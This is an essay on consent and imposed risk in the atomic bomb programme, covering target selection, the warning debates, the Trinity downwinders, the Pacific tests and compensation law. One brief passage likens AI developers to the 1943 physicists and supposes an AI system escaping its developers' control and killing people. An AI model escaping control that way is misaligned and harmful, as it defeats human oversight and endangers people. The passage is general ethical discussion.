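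The Quebec Agreement protected the British and the Americans from each other's bombs. It mentioned everyone else only as "third parties" against whom the two governments might jointly decide to use the weapon. British consent therefore could not stand in for that of anyone in Hiroshima, though nobody would expect countries at war to ask their enemy's permission. The agreement did not protect the ranchers of New Mexico either. A test at home was not a use against third parties, so Roosevelt's government did not need even Churchill's consent to carry one out.

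## Japanese civilians: does consent matter when people are the target?

Nobody knows how many people the atomic bombs killed. The historian Alex Wellerstein (2020) found in *How many people died at Hiroshima and Nagasaki* that most sources give one of two totals. The low total, from American military surveys in the 1940s, is about 110,000 (70,000 in Hiroshima and 40,000 in Nagasaki). The high total, from a recount by Japanese and foreign scientists in the 1970s, is about 210,000 (140,000 in Hiroshima and 70,000 in Nagasaki).

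The totals differ mainly because nobody is sure how many people were in the two cities. The American teams used school records and other evidence to work out what share of people died at each distance from the explosion. About a kilometre away in Hiroshima, some 98 per cent of schoolchildren died. To get a total, the teams also needed the population, but official figures left many people out. The recount added some of them, such as commuters and Korean forced labourers. Wellerstein sees no good reason to take a midpoint between the totals, and he is wary of any moral argument that works with only one of them.

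Many of the people in the two cities when the bombs fell were in Japan against their will. Korea was then a Japanese colony. Hiroshima Peace Media Center's *Striving to fill voids in Hiroshima, Part 6* reports that a Korean survivors' association put the Korean dead in Hiroshima at 30,000, though an official at the city's museum said that no estimate so far had a solid basis. According to a campaigner quoted in HNN's *Koreans Also Died from the Hiroshima and Nagasaki Bombings*, most of the Korean victims in the two cities were forced labourers in arms factories, and others were landless farmers who had come to look for work. About a dozen captured American airmen also died in Hiroshima, and Nagasaki had a camp for Dutch, British and Australian prisoners.

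### Choosing the cities

Officers and scientists met on 10 and 11 May 1945 in the office of Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, to discuss where to drop the bomb. They wanted important targets in built-up areas more than three miles across that a blast could damage effectively and American bombers were unlikely to attack before August (Target Committee, 1945). They put Kyoto first, partly because its people were "more apt to appreciate the significance of such a weapon". Hiroshima, which came second, had an army depot and a port, and the hills around it might focus the blast and destroy a large part of the city. The committee would accept a small military target only if it lay inside a much larger area that the blast would also damage, in case the bomb missed.

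The committee also discussed what would happen if a bomber had to return with its bomb. The landing would endanger the American base, but a crash and a nuclear explosion were both unlikely enough that the members called this "a justifiable risk". It was a risk in the ordinary sense, a chance of harm that everyone hoped to avoid, whereas the people of Kyoto would be in danger if everything went to plan.

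On 28 May the committee decided to aim the first bomb at the centre of whichever city was chosen and to ignore the factories, which were small, scattered and mostly on the outskirts. *Four Days in May* (Malloy, 2009) describes how Stimson, the secretary of war, and George Marshall, the army chief of staff, came close to a different policy the next day. Neither had seen the committee's advice. Marshall suggested hitting a purely military target first, such as a large naval base. If that did not end the war, he said, the United States could name several manufacturing areas and warn people to leave before destroying them. On 30 May, Stimson made Groves hand over the committee's report and rejected Kyoto.

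But Stimson gave way on the larger point on 31 May, at a meeting of the Interim Committee, which advised him on atomic policy. He said the attack could not concentrate on a civilian area but should make "a profound psychological impression on as many of the inhabitants as possible". The chemist James Conant suggested a vital war plant with many workers, "closely surrounded by workers' houses". The others agreed to this and to giving no warning. The historian Barton Bernstein reads this as an uneasy endorsement of terror bombing, since the houses would contain women and children (cited in Burr 2005, *The Atomic Bomb and the End of World War II*).

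Malloy thinks Stimson deceived himself by treating the target as mainly military. Groves made that easier, because he apparently never told Stimson that the Target Committee had decided to ignore the factories. The bomber crews later chose their own aiming points to do the most damage to the city as a whole.

President Truman may have understood even less. On 25 July he wrote in his diary that he had told Stimson to make soldiers and sailors the target "and not women and children". Some historians think he was fooling himself, but Wellerstein argues in *The Most Awful Responsibility* that he sincerely misunderstood the plan. On 10 August, the day after the bombing of Nagasaki, Truman told his cabinet that he had ordered a halt to the atomic bombing and that he disliked killing "all those kids". If Wellerstein is right, Truman, the only elected American who could have stopped the attack on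 Hiroshima, did not know that it would kill mostly civilians.

### Warning and demonstration

On 11 June 1945, several scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory argued in *The Franck Report* against using the bomb on Japan without warning (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945). They proposed demonstrating it to representatives of the Allied nations in a desert or on a barren island. If Japan fought on, they wrote, the United States might use the bomb with the approval of those nations and the American public, perhaps after telling the Japanese to surrender or at least leave the target area.

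The Franck Report's proposal was closer to collective authorisation than anything the government did, although the people to be bombed would have had no vote. The report was mainly concerned about an arms race. It also doubted that Americans would support using the bomb if they understood its effects, because polls showed that the public opposed using poison gas on Japan even to win the war sooner.

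Four senior scientists, Oppenheimer, Arthur Compton, Enrico Fermi and Ernest Lawrence, disagreed. Their Scientific Panel report, *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1945), dated 16 June, said they could propose "no technical demonstration likely to bring an end to the war" and saw no acceptable alternative to direct military use. They added that they had no special competence in political or military problems, and Oppenheimer later said, "We didn't know beans about the military situation in Japan." This matters because whether a demonstration would work depended on how the Japanese government would react.

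There were also practical objections, since the bomb might fail in front of its audience and there was very little material to make another. On 21 June the Interim Committee again recommended an attack without warning and proposed cancelling the clause of the Quebec Agreement that required British consent. One member, Ralph Bard of the Navy Department, dissented six days later and asked for a preliminary warning to Japan.

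In July, Compton had Daniels poll the Chicago scientists. *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists* (Daniels, 1945) reported 150 votes, from about two-thirds of the academic staff in the sections polled.

| Procedure | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Use the bomb in whatever way is militarily most effective | 23 | 15% |
| Give a military demonstration in Japan, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 69 | 46% |
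| Give a demonstration in the United States with Japanese representatives present, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 39 | 26% |
| Demonstrate the bomb publicly but withhold military use | 16 | 11% |
| Keep the bomb as secret as possible and do not use it in this war | 3 | 2% |

Only 19 of the 150 voted against any military use, but 108 wanted a demonstration and another chance for Japan to surrender before full use. The most popular option, a "military demonstration in Japan", was also the vaguest. It could mean an explosion in a remote place or an attack on a naval base, and the attack would have killed people.

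The physicist Leo Szilard, who had worked on the Franck Report, tried to reach the president directly. In his first petition, preserved in *Leo Szilard's Petition to the President* (1945), he asked Truman to rule out atomic attacks in the present phase of the war. It got 59 signatures in Chicago, but he never submitted it. Hoping for wider support, he asked for less in *A Petition to the President of the United States* (1945), dated 17 July. He and 69 others signed this version, which said an attack could not be justified unless the United States first published detailed surrender terms and Japan refused them. Burr says Truman never saw it.

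The Allies demanded surrender on 26 July, threatening "prompt and utter destruction", but they mentioned neither the atomic bomb nor any city. The decision to surrender also lay with leaders in Tokyo whom the people of Hiroshima could not control. A warning to leave, of the kind Marshall had suggested, would have gone to the residents themselves and given many of them a way to escape, although it would not have given them a chance to consent or refuse.

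### Killing people as a means

If a country needed its enemy's consent before attacking, no country could defend itself, because an invader would refuse. The bombing of Hiroshima therefore cannot have been wrong only because the people there had not consented. The Japanese sailors whose ships the Americans sank had not consented either, and few people think that each sinking was a crime.

The more serious charge is that the United States killed Japanese civilians to force their government to surrender. Suppose one pilot bombs an ammunition depot, knowing that the explosion will kill fifty civilians who live nearby, and another bombs fifty civilians in a market square so that the rest of the town will beg for peace. None of the victims consented in either case, but most people would judge the second pilot much more harshly. The first would be glad to find the houses empty, while the second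 pilot's plan depends on killing people.

In *Mr Truman's Degree*, a pamphlet written after Oxford decided to give Truman an honorary degree in 1956, the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe argued that killing innocent people as a means to an end is always murder. By "innocent" she meant people who are neither fighting nor supplying others with the means to fight, whatever they think of the war. She accepted that an attack on a military target might kill such people without being murder.

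On this view, it matters a great deal whether the planners were more like the first pilot or the second. They very likely wanted the killing of civilians to be part of the shock, although a defender could say that they wanted to destroy buildings and frighten the survivors, and that the deaths were a side effect. A warning would have let people leave and still left plenty of witnesses to the destruction, but the planners decided against one. They had other reasons for that, including the fear that the bomb might fail after a public threat. But they had also chosen a populated city to impress as many of its inhabitants as possible, and the Target Committee had liked Kyoto because of the people who lived there.

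This charge also does not depend on probability. If the bomb had failed to explode over Hiroshima, the crew would still have tried to destroy a city full of people.

Both cities contained military targets, including a depot and port in Hiroshima and large arms factories in Nagasaki. This would be a good reply to the objection that civilians were the target if the Americans had aimed at those places and accepted some civilian deaths nearby. But the Target Committee had decided to aim at city centres, even though most of the important factories were elsewhere. The Nagasaki bomb exploded over an industrial valley only because it missed the planned aiming point.

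The workers themselves are a harder case. In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), the philosopher Michael Walzer allows attacks on munitions workers in their factories but not in their homes. His rule would permit targeting Conant's war plant, but not the houses around it.

Walzer does allow a country to attack civilians in what he calls a supreme emergency, when it faces an imminent danger of an extreme kind and has no other defence. He thinks Britain was in that position for a time, when it stood almost alone against Nazi Germany, but the United States was not in August 1945. Japan's navy had virtually ceased to exist, American submarines were cutting off its home islands, and it could not have conquered America. Walzer thinks the Americans should have tried to negotiate, and accepted less than unconditional surrender, before killing civilians on that scale.

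### The lives that a shorter war saved

The most common defence of the bombings is that they saved more lives than they took. American Scientist's *The Ongoing Story of Hiroshima and Nagasaki* (2018), a dialogue between three invented students, gives many of the figures. The Americans planned to land nearly 800,000 ground troops on the southern island of Kyushu from 1 November, and more than a million near Tokyo the following March. Forecasts of American losses ranged from 31,000 dead, wounded or missing in the first month to half a million deaths overall. Japanese losses would probably have been much higher, as they were on the Philippine island of Luzon, where the Americans suffered 31,000 casualties and the Japanese more than 150,000.

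People were also dying far from Japan. One of the students cites a United Nations figure of about 400,000 deaths a month in East Asia and the Pacific, counting soldiers and civilians, or roughly 13,000 a day. At that rate, the bombs saved lives overall if they shortened the war by more than about eight days, using the low estimate of deaths in the two cities, or sixteen days, using the high one. This is a rough guide, since hunger and disease don't stop on the day of a surrender, but the argument can be strong even without counting deaths from an invasion.

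Anyone defending the bombing still has to show that nothing less harmful would have worked. Malloy finds no evidence that senior officials ever considered whether to use the bomb, as opposed to how, where and when. Joseph Grew, a former ambassador to Japan, told Truman on 28 May that the greatest obstacle to surrender was Japanese fear for the emperor's position. The next day Stimson and Marshall put off deciding whether to offer a guarantee of that position. Historians disagree about whether a guarantee would have helped. Burr reports that Gar Alperovitz thinks a guarantee combined with a Soviet declaration of war would have been enough, while Herbert Bix doubts that a clear statement about the emperor would have produced a surrender.

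Trying something milder first would have carried risks too. If the Americans had demonstrated the bomb on 6 August, failed to secure a surrender, and attacked a city three days later, the war would have lasted three days longer, with about 40,000 more deaths at the rate above. The demonstration would also have used one of the two bombs that were ready, and the next was more than a week away. A demonstration with almost no chance of success would not have justified those losses. The Scientific Panel thought the chance was poor, but nobody with expert knowledge of Japan took part in the Interim Committee's meetings, so its members were guessing about the most important question, whether a demonstration would work.

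Anscombe did not dispute that the bombs had probably prevented a larger slaughter, given the Allies' demand for unconditional surrender. She denied that this made using them permissible, for much the same reason that a surgeon may not kill one patient to save five. She also blamed the demand for making such methods seem necessary. People who think rights give way when the stakes are high enough can reject her absolute ban, but they would still need better evidence than the planners had that killing so many civilians was the only way to prevent the larger slaughter.

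### Whether Hiroshima had reason to accept

Some of the lives saved would have been Japanese, so another possible defence is that the people of Hiroshima had good reason to accept the risk, as contractualists require, even though nobody asked them.

This works fairly well for someone who did not know where the bombs would fall. Japan had about 72 million people, so the two bombs gave the average person between a one in 650 and a one in 340 chance of dying. The alternatives were more firebombing, which had killed about 100,000 people in Tokyo in one night in March; a blockade that was causing hunger; and an invasion that might have been worse than either. If a longer war would have killed one person in a hundred, a Japanese family that did not know which cities were in danger would have been safer with the bombs.

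The calculation is very different for Hiroshima. Estimates put between 250,000 and 350,000 people in the city that morning, and the bomb killed between 28 and 40 per cent of them. Hiroshima's people would have gained from the attack only if a longer war would have killed at least that share of them. Even the great Tokyo raid killed only a few per cent of a city of several million. The Target Committee had noted that Hiroshima's rivers made it a poor target for firebombing, and neither planned landing was near it. Some of its people might have chosen to risk their lives for the rest of the country, but nobody else could make that choice for them.

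Hiroshima was also largely undamaged because the planners wanted an undamaged target and had looked for cities that the air force would leave alone until August. Stimson told Truman on 6 June that he feared ordinary bombing would wreck Japan so thoroughly that the new weapon "would not have a fair background to show its strength".

The order of 25 July named Hiroshima, Kokura, Niigata and Nagasaki as targets, but not Osaka, and the weather would help decide which of the four the bombers hit. The people of Hiroshima did not know about the list, so their risk may have looked no greater to them than anyone else's. But the planners knew, so they could not justify the attack to a woman in Hiroshima by citing the odds for the average person in Japan. Even a fair lottery among all Japanese cities would have answered only her complaint about being singled out. She could still have objected that the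 Americans were killing her to influence her government.

There is also a problem with counting the firebombing and the blockade as reasons for a Japanese civilian to accept the atomic bomb. If a robber offers to break your arm instead of your leg, you have a good reason to choose the arm, but that does not justify his breaking it. The Americans controlled the raids and the blockade, so they could not treat them as natural disasters from which the bomb would rescue people. The Japanese government was also responsible, since it kept its people in a lost war without asking them.

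Civilians under Japanese occupation had a much better claim. A Chinese villager had not chosen the war, and another month of it might kill him. His objection to delay was as serious as the Hiroshima woman's objection to the bomb, and a great many people were in his position. That was a powerful reason to end the war quickly, but it did not give the Hiroshima woman a reason to accept being killed. Anyone who defends the bombing for the villager's sake has to defend sacrificing her.

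### The people who built the bomb and the people who aimed it

A physicist who joined the project in 1943 did not know whether the bomb would work, whether anyone would use it, or against whom. Many physicists joined because they feared a German bomb. In May 1943 the committee supervising the project thought the best target would be a Japanese fleet in the Pacific harbour of Truk. Such a physicist helped create an uncertain risk to unknown people, and he could reasonably hope that the bomb would never kill a civilian. What he did was quite different from what the members of the Target Committee did, because they chose cities from a list and had a note of what lay in each.

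Many people at Los Alamos were in between. Malloy says that from 1944 its scientists and engineers were designing a bomb to destroy the light buildings common in Japanese cities. By December 1944, William Parsons, who ran the ordnance work, thought the only open question was which city to hit first. An engineer who improved the bomb's blast in 1945 had not chosen the victims, but if he knew the plan, he could no longer say the danger was remote or the people were unknown.

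The Chicago scientists had also helped create the danger, and many of them tried to limit it once Germany was defeated. In *Szilard petition, cover letter*, Szilard (1945) compared scientists who kept silent with Germans who had failed to protest against the Nazis. The comparison was harsh on colleagues who thought the bomb would save lives. But he was right that the scientists were still responsible for the weapon even though they had no say over its targets.

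Frontier developers are not accused of aiming at anyone. Ord points out that new technologies such as AI, unlike the bomb, are not weapons. Every company's plans would go better if catastrophic AI risk disappeared. Developers can still be accused of imposing a risk, which can be very serious even when no one is targeted, as when a drunk driver speeds through a crowd. An army that used an AI model to attack civilians would face the charge of targeting them, as might a company that knowingly helped it.

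The physicist of 1943 is therefore a better comparison for an AI researcher than the Target Committee is. But the physicist could tell himself that his work would hurt nobody unless a government later decided to use it, and that the government might decide well. If an AI system escaped its developers' control and killed people, nobody would have had to choose a target or give an order.

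## People living downwind of nuclear tests: exposed, uninformed and compensated late

The army exploded the first atomic bomb before dawn on 16 July 1945, in a test called Trinity, on a steel tower in a New Mexico desert valley that the planners considered remote. Thousands of people lived within 40 miles of the tower, some only 12 miles away, and nearly half a million within 150 miles, according to *U.S. lawmakers move urgently to recognize survivors* (Blume, 2021). The four surrounding counties had about 37,500 residents (Couig, Lavin and colleagues, 2024, *The Public Health Crisis Conceptual Model*).

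The CDC, the main US public health agency, concluded in 2010 that officials had not warned these people before the test, evacuated them or told them about the health hazards afterwards. It put radiation levels in some public areas at 10,000 times what is now allowed. That figure compares exposure rates, which fell quickly. In the worst canyon, the level was about 20 roentgens (an old unit of radiation exposure) an hour three hours after the explosion, 6 by early afternoon and 0.5 the next evening.

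### What the planners knew

In March 1940 the physicists Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls wrote a secret memorandum in Britain that helped start work on the bomb. In it they already warned that wind would spread radioactive material and probably kill many civilians, as Tucker and Alvarez (2019) point out in *Trinity*. Frisch and Peierls wanted an organisation to measure the danger so that people could be told to stay away.

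CDC's *The Trinity Test*, a draft chapter of the 2010 report, describes how the army chose the site. The scientists wanted a place far from towns but close to Los Alamos. General Groves also required that no Native Americans live on the land, because he did not want to deal with the secretary of the interior. He preferred a site in California until he learned that he would need permission from its commander, General Patton, whom he disliked. Groves considered whose permission he would need and chose a site where he had to ask fewer people.

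When Groves heard the plans for the test in April 1945, his first questions were about legal claims. He decided not to warn nearby ranchers and townspeople because "the danger seemed modest given the proper weather". In June, two Los Alamos physicists calculated that fallout could be much heavier and more widespread than expected. Tucker and Alvarez say that Groves thought this alarmist until Stafford Warren, his chief medical officer, pointed out the risk of lawsuits.

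The army then prepared quite thoroughly. Intelligence agents tried to map every person living within 40 miles, and 160 soldiers waited with vehicles in case they had to move people. The doctors set the limit for the public at 75 roentgens over two weeks. The laboratory normally limited its own workers to 0.1 roentgens a day, or 1.4 over two weeks, though for the test it allowed them 5 in a single exposure. The doctors were trying to prevent radiation sickness and had given little thought to cancers that might appear decades later. They seem to have believed that 75 roentgens would do no lasting injury, but they did not tell the people who might receive that dose.

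### The house near the canyon

On the morning of the test, the monitors measured 6.5 roentgens an hour near the settlement of Bingham and noted that this was "getting close to the evacuation limit". In a canyon a few miles away they measured 15 to 20, at or above the limit for a peak reading, but they believed nobody lived there. The soldiers who were to carry out any evacuation went off duty at one o'clock.

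The next day two doctors visited the canyon and found an adobe house about a mile from the highest readings. An elderly couple named Ratliff lived there with their young grandson. The army had left them off its map and had also missed another family nearby. Scientists later estimated the dose at the Ratliffs' house at 47 roentgens over two weeks, not counting anything they swallowed or breathed in. That was below the limit for the public but about 33 times what the laboratory's everyday rule allowed its workers. The doctors decided the radiation no longer called for a "hasty evacuation".

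The Ratliffs drank rainwater that ran off their tin roof into a cistern, and it rained the night after the test. Mr Ratliff remembered that the ground looked as if light snow had covered it. Barbara Kent, who was 13 and at a dance camp near Ruidoso, told Blume that she and the other girls played in the falling flakes and rubbed them on their faces.

Confusion explains some of this. The monitors drove out of radio range, and Joseph Shonka, who worked on the CDC study, thinks the command centre failed to order an evacuation because it did not know whether radiation had exceeded the limits. The CDC gives more weight to secrecy and the fear of legal claims. Lost radio contact could explain only what happened on 16 July. By the 17th the doctors had been in the Ratliffs' yard, and there is no record of anyone telling the family to stop drinking from the cistern.

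The newspapers reported that an ammunition store had blown up without hurting anyone. Over the next two years, medical staff and intelligence agents visited the Ratliffs at least seven times, always under a pretext, to see whether they looked ill. The army also bought 75 cattle, many with radiation burns on their backs, and sent most of them to Tennessee for long-term observation. Louis Hempelmann, who ran the health group at Los Alamos, said in 1986 that a few people had probably received too much radiation but that neither they nor the laboratory could prove it, "so we just assumed we got away with it."

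### Estimating the harm

Nobody had followed the health of the people in the fallout, so later researchers had to calculate the harm. The National Cancer Institute, a federal research agency, spent about seven years doing so. Wyland (2020), in *Up to 1,000 ‘downwinders’ likely got cancer from Trinity test, study says*, reports that its researchers interviewed 210 elderly residents about what people had eaten and drunk in the 1940s. Simon, Bouville and colleagues (2020), in *Estimated Radiation Doses Received by New Mexico Residents*, combined such accounts with readings taken soon after the test to estimate the doses that five organs had received from 63 radioactive substances.

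Cahoon, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Projected Cancer Risks to Residents of New Mexico*, applied the doses to the state's whole population in July 1945, which they put at 581,489. They took the relation between dose and cancer mainly from survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and projected the number of extra cancer cases between 1945 and 2034.

| Type of cancer | Extra cases from Trinity (90% range) | Share of all such cases |
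|---|---|---|
| Solid cancers, except thyroid and most skin cancers | 210–460 | 0.12–0.25% |
| Thyroid cancer | 80–530 | 3.6–20% |
| Leukaemia, except one chronic type | up to 10 | 0.02–0.31% |

The ends of these ranges add up to 290 and 1,000, the totals usually given in news reports. New Mexicans of that generation would have had about 183,000 solid cancers without the test, so most of the cancers in the state had other causes. Trinity may account for a much larger share of thyroid cancers, between 17 and 58 per cent in the five counties with the heaviest fallout. Small children there got the highest doses. The thyroids of one- and two-year-olds received an average of 170 milligrays (a unit of absorbed radiation), compared with 39 for adults in the same counties and 2.2 for adults elsewhere.

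These numbers are rough because Cahoon and colleagues had to rely on memories of meals eaten seventy years earlier, and they do not cover the Navajo Nation. But the researchers also chose not to apply a common adjustment for low doses that would have reduced the number of cases. Shonka told Blume that the study did not adequately account for early fallout. Tina Cordova, who helped found a group of Trinity downwinders in 2005, has collected more than 1,000 health surveys and says that everyone who answered reports an illness that radiation can cause. But people who are ill have the most reason to answer, so the surveys cannot show how many cases the fallout caused.

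Fallout also travelled far beyond New Mexico. *Reconstruction of fallout deposition from U.S. atmospheric nuclear tests* (Philippe, Alzner and colleagues, 2026; first posted in 2023) used historical weather data to simulate the paths of nine million particles for ten days after each of 94 explosions in New Mexico and Nevada. For 31 of the Nevada tower tests, 97 per cent of its county figures were within a factor of ten of earlier official estimates, and 59 per cent were within a factor of two. The model showed Trinity's fallout reaching 46 states. When the researchers varied the weather data to allow for errors, six out of ten runs gave 46 states and four gave 45.

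Philippe and colleagues stress that the amount of radioactive material on the ground does not measure the harm to people. The risk was presumably tiny in most of those 46 states. But the result shows that the government could not have got consent from everyone the test exposed, though it could have gone to the Ratliffs' house and asked them.

### The infant deaths of 1945

In October 1947 Kathryn Behnke, a chiropractor in Roswell, wrote to Warren that she recalled about 35 infant deaths in the town in August 1945. Warren's assistant answered that he could find no relevant data and assured her that people's safety and health were "not in any way endangered". He had not looked at the state's records, which he received only the following January.

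Tucker and Alvarez examined infant deaths in New Mexico. Of every 1,000 babies born there, 89.1 died in infancy in 1944, 100.8 in 1945 and 78.2 in 1946. They calculated that an infant's risk of dying was 56 per cent higher than normal in the three months from August 1945, and that the odds of this happening by chance were less than one in a million. They found no heatwave or flood that could explain the increase.

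Ruling out chance does not show that fallout was the cause. The state's infant death rate rose by 13 per cent in 1945, and the rate in the counties where the army had measured fallout rose somewhat more, by 21 per cent, give or take six. In Roswell it rose by 52 per cent, although Roswell is south-east of the test site and most of the fallout went north-east. The National Cancer Institute's estimates also weigh against fallout as the cause. They put the average dose to an infant's bone marrow in the five worst counties at about 5 milligrays, hundreds of times less than a dose that kills within weeks.

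Averages can obscure higher doses at places like the Ratliff ranch, which received closer to 450 milligrays. The institute's figures may also be too low if Shonka is right. The institute told Blume that it had not investigated the infant deaths because they were "not a cancer effect". Fallout probably does not explain most of the increase, but the families are still waiting for a proper study. Warren's assistant had no grounds for the assurance he gave Behnke, whatever the cause of the deaths.

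### Reassurance in Nevada

After Trinity, Groves recommended that any future test site have no people within 150 miles. In January 1951 the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that had taken over the bomb programme, began testing in Nevada, 65 miles from Las Vegas. It exploded about 100 bombs above ground there.

These tests were public, and tourists went to watch them. Before the first one, the commission handed out notices saying it expected no danger outside the test range. In a mid-1950s booklet for local residents, it called them "active participants" in the nation's test programme, but they had never joined the programme and could leave it only by moving away.

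In May 1953 a nuclear test called Harry dropped heavy fallout on St George, Utah, and officials told people there to stay indoors for a few hours. The Atomic Energy Commission went on testing in Nevada for years, so it could evidently warn residents without having to stop the tests.

People who stayed in St George after 1951 did not tacitly consent to the risk by staying. They knew about the tests, but the commission had told them there was no danger, and nobody can accept a risk that the authorities have said does not exist. On Bromwich and Millum's account of consent, this reassurance was arguably worse than silence, because the commission wanted people's cooperation and was controlling the information they would use to decide whether to give it.

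Nearly 1,200 people sued the government in *Allen v. United States*. In 1984 a federal judge in Utah, Bruce Jenkins, ruled on 24 sample cases and found for ten of the plaintiffs. He accepted that the law protected the decision to test bombs, because that was a matter of high policy, but not officials who had carelessly failed to measure the fallout and warn people about it. An appeals court reversed his decision in 1987, without finding that the government had taken proper care. It held that the choice of safety measures and public warnings was also a matter of policy, over which citizens could not sue. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

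### Bikini and Rongelap

The United States also tested bombs in the Marshall Islands, which its forces had captured from Japan in 1944. After church one Sunday in February 1946, the American military governor, Commodore Ben Wyatt, asked the 167 people of the island of Bikini whether they would leave for a while so that his country could test bombs for the good of mankind. Their leader, Juda, answered that they would go, trusting in God.

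It is hard to call this valid consent. The US government had already chosen Bikini, and nothing suggests that a refusal would have changed its plans. Wyatt was an officer of the occupying power, so the islanders had good reason to doubt that they could say no to him. They also thought they were agreeing to a short absence, but the United States exploded 23 bombs at Bikini over the next twelve years. Some families returned around 1970 but had to leave again in 1978 because they were taking in too much radioactive material from local food. Wyatt may have believed that the move would be temporary, in which case he did not deceive the islanders, but they still had no real power to refuse.

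The navy moved the people of Rongelap, about 100 miles east of Bikini, as a precaution during the first tests in 1946. It did not move them before Castle Bravo on 1 March 1954, a hydrogen bomb test that was about two and a half times as powerful as the bomb's designers had predicted. Fallout fell on the island for hours, and children played in it. The Americans evacuated their own weather observers from a neighbouring atoll the next day and the people of Rongelap the day after that.

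Takahashi, Schoemaker and colleagues (2007), in *The Relationship of Thyroid Cancer with Radiation Exposure from Nuclear Weapon Testing*, call the Bravo test the source of the most serious exposures in the Marshall Islands. In the 1990s they examined 3,709 people born before the test, about 60 per cent of those still alive, and diagnosed 30 thyroid cancers, some of which would have developed anyway. The explosion was larger than its planners expected, which they can plead in their defence, but they had moved the same people for much smaller bombs eight years earlier and so knew how to evacuate them.

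### Warning people without asking them

Even if the Trinity test was completely justified because it would help to end the war, it did not require a small boy to drink contaminated rainwater. Asking the Ratliffs for permission would have let them stop the test, whereas warning them would only have let them protect themselves. People who think the stakes were high enough to go ahead without asking can therefore agree with people who think consent was essential that the army should have warned the family. A warning alone would not satisfy the second group, since a family told to cover its cistern has still not agreed to the test.

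Warning people would also have taken little extra effort, because the soldiers, vehicles and maps were already in place. The cover story said that gas shells in the ammunition store might make it desirable to move a few civilians out of their homes, so the army could have evacuated the canyon without mentioning a bomb. The army would have been lying to the Ratliffs about the reason, but they would have been safer. Cahoon and colleagues estimate that people received more than 90 per cent of their lifetime dose in the first year. Radioactive iodine, the main danger to the thyroid, loses half its radioactivity every eight days, so keeping children off local milk for a month or two would have prevented much of the harm.

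The need for secrecy can justify the army's failure to warn people before the test. If it had warned thousands of people, somebody would very likely have talked, and Groves was anxious that no news should alert Japan. Secrecy may also justify hiding the true cause of the explosion until the Americans announced the bombing of Hiroshima on 6 August. But it cannot justify leaving the Ratliffs where they were, because the army could have used its cover story to explain moving them.

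After that, the defence is very weak. The government released its official account of the project that month but, as Couig and colleagues note, still did not tell the New Mexicans what had fallen on them. The risk that the Soviet Union might learn something about the bomb's design from a chemical analysis of its fallout could justify keeping the laboratory results secret, but not continuing to invent pretexts for visiting a ranch.

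Telling people the truth in August would have been too late to prevent most of the harm to their thyroids, because about five-sixths of the radioactive iodine had already decayed. But it would still have let them change their water supply, see a doctor sooner about a lump in the neck, keep records in case they fell ill, and sue. The army had feared lawsuits from the start, but that fear did not justify keeping injured people uninformed.

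### Payment after eighty years

In 1990 Congress passed the Radiation Exposure Compensation Act, which apologised to people living downwind of the Nevada tests and gave those with certain cancers $50,000 each. Kimball (2024), in *Congress Must Expand Support for Downwinders*, says the act covered 22 mostly rural counties in Arizona, Nevada and Utah, and that the whole programme, which also compensates uranium miners, had paid $2.6 billion to more than 41,000 claimants by February 2024. Soldiers and officials who had taken part in the Trinity test could claim too, but the civilians downwind of it could not.

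Nobody has given a good reason for leaving them out. Bill Richardson, who represented part of New Mexico in Congress in 1990, told Blume that he remembered no opposition to including them, only a lack of awareness. This is plausible, and the government's silence is partly to blame. The Act grew out of lawsuits by Nevada downwinders and Navajo miners, and people who do not know what happened to them are unlikely to sue. A 2021 letter to Congress, printed alongside Tucker and Alvarez's article in the House records, complains that in 2005 the National Academies advised against adding anyone, based on a fallout study that had left out Trinity.

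The Senate voted 69 to 30 to expand the programme, but House leaders blocked the bill and the programme lapsed in June 2024. Congress revived it in July 2025 as part of a large budget law and included Trinity's downwinders for the first time. Los Alamos County's *Radiation Exposure Compensation Act Information* confirmed in January 2026 that New Mexicans could claim $100,000. Claimants must show that they lived in a covered area during the covered period and had a listed disease, but they don't have to show that radiation caused it. If the exposed person has died, a surviving spouse, child, parent or grandchild can claim instead.

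If Cahoon and colleagues are right, most of these payments will probably go to people whose cancers were not caused by Trinity. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, reportedly objected to the earlier bill partly for this reason. But nobody can tell which cancers the fallout caused, and the officials who could have collected the evidence chose not to. It would be unfair to deny victims payment because of that choice. The payments make more sense as redress for being exposed and misled, which happened to everyone downwind, than as damages for a particular tumour. If that is their purpose, though, it is odd to pay only people who became ill.

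The law still excludes many people. Axios' *Trinity Test-area residents to finally get reparations 80 years later* lists Guam, Montana, Colorado and parts of Arizona and Nevada as places left out, and reports that Congress removed health coverage from the final version. The families of babies who died in 1945 get nothing, because the law covers downwinders only for cancers. The Marshall Islanders have a separate settlement, and the tribunal that handled their claims awarded about $2 billion more than its fund could pay.

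A bill introduced in 2026 would extend compensation further, to people in Guam, Colorado, Montana and the rest of Nevada and Arizona, according to the Office of Rep. Moylan's *RECA FAQs*. It would also let the president add other groups that petition to be included, and it would cover several more diseases, including uterine and skin cancer. Kent, who played in the flakes at the dance camp, says she has had both.

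The $100,000 payment is substantial, and Cordova told reporters in 2025 that she was grateful and relieved. She had earlier said that the downwinders also hoped for an apology. Hayenhjelm distinguishes replacing a stolen bicycle from answering for the theft. Similarly, money can help with hospital bills, but it does not give an explanation to a family that doctors kept visiting without saying why. The payment also comes too late for most of the people who were owed it. Claims close at the end of 2027, when anyone who was an adult on the day of the test will be at least 100.

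## The fear of igniting the atmosphere: how small must a risk to everyone be?

In July 1942 a small group of physicists met in Berkeley, California, to work out how an atomic bomb might behave. Robert Oppenheimer led the discussions, and Hans Bethe, Edward Teller and Emil Konopinski took part, according to *The earliest DT nuclear fusion discoveries* (2023). An atomic bomb gets its energy from fission, the splitting of heavy nuclei. Teller was already more interested in fusion, the joining of light ones, because Enrico Fermi had suggested in 1941 that a fission explosion might be hot enough to start fusion in deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. Teller asked what such an explosion would do to the air, which is mostly nitrogen, because nitrogen nuclei can fuse too.

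Fallout endangered some people much more than others, but a fire in the atmosphere would have killed everybody, in neutral Sweden as well as in New Mexico.

### What the physicists knew before the test

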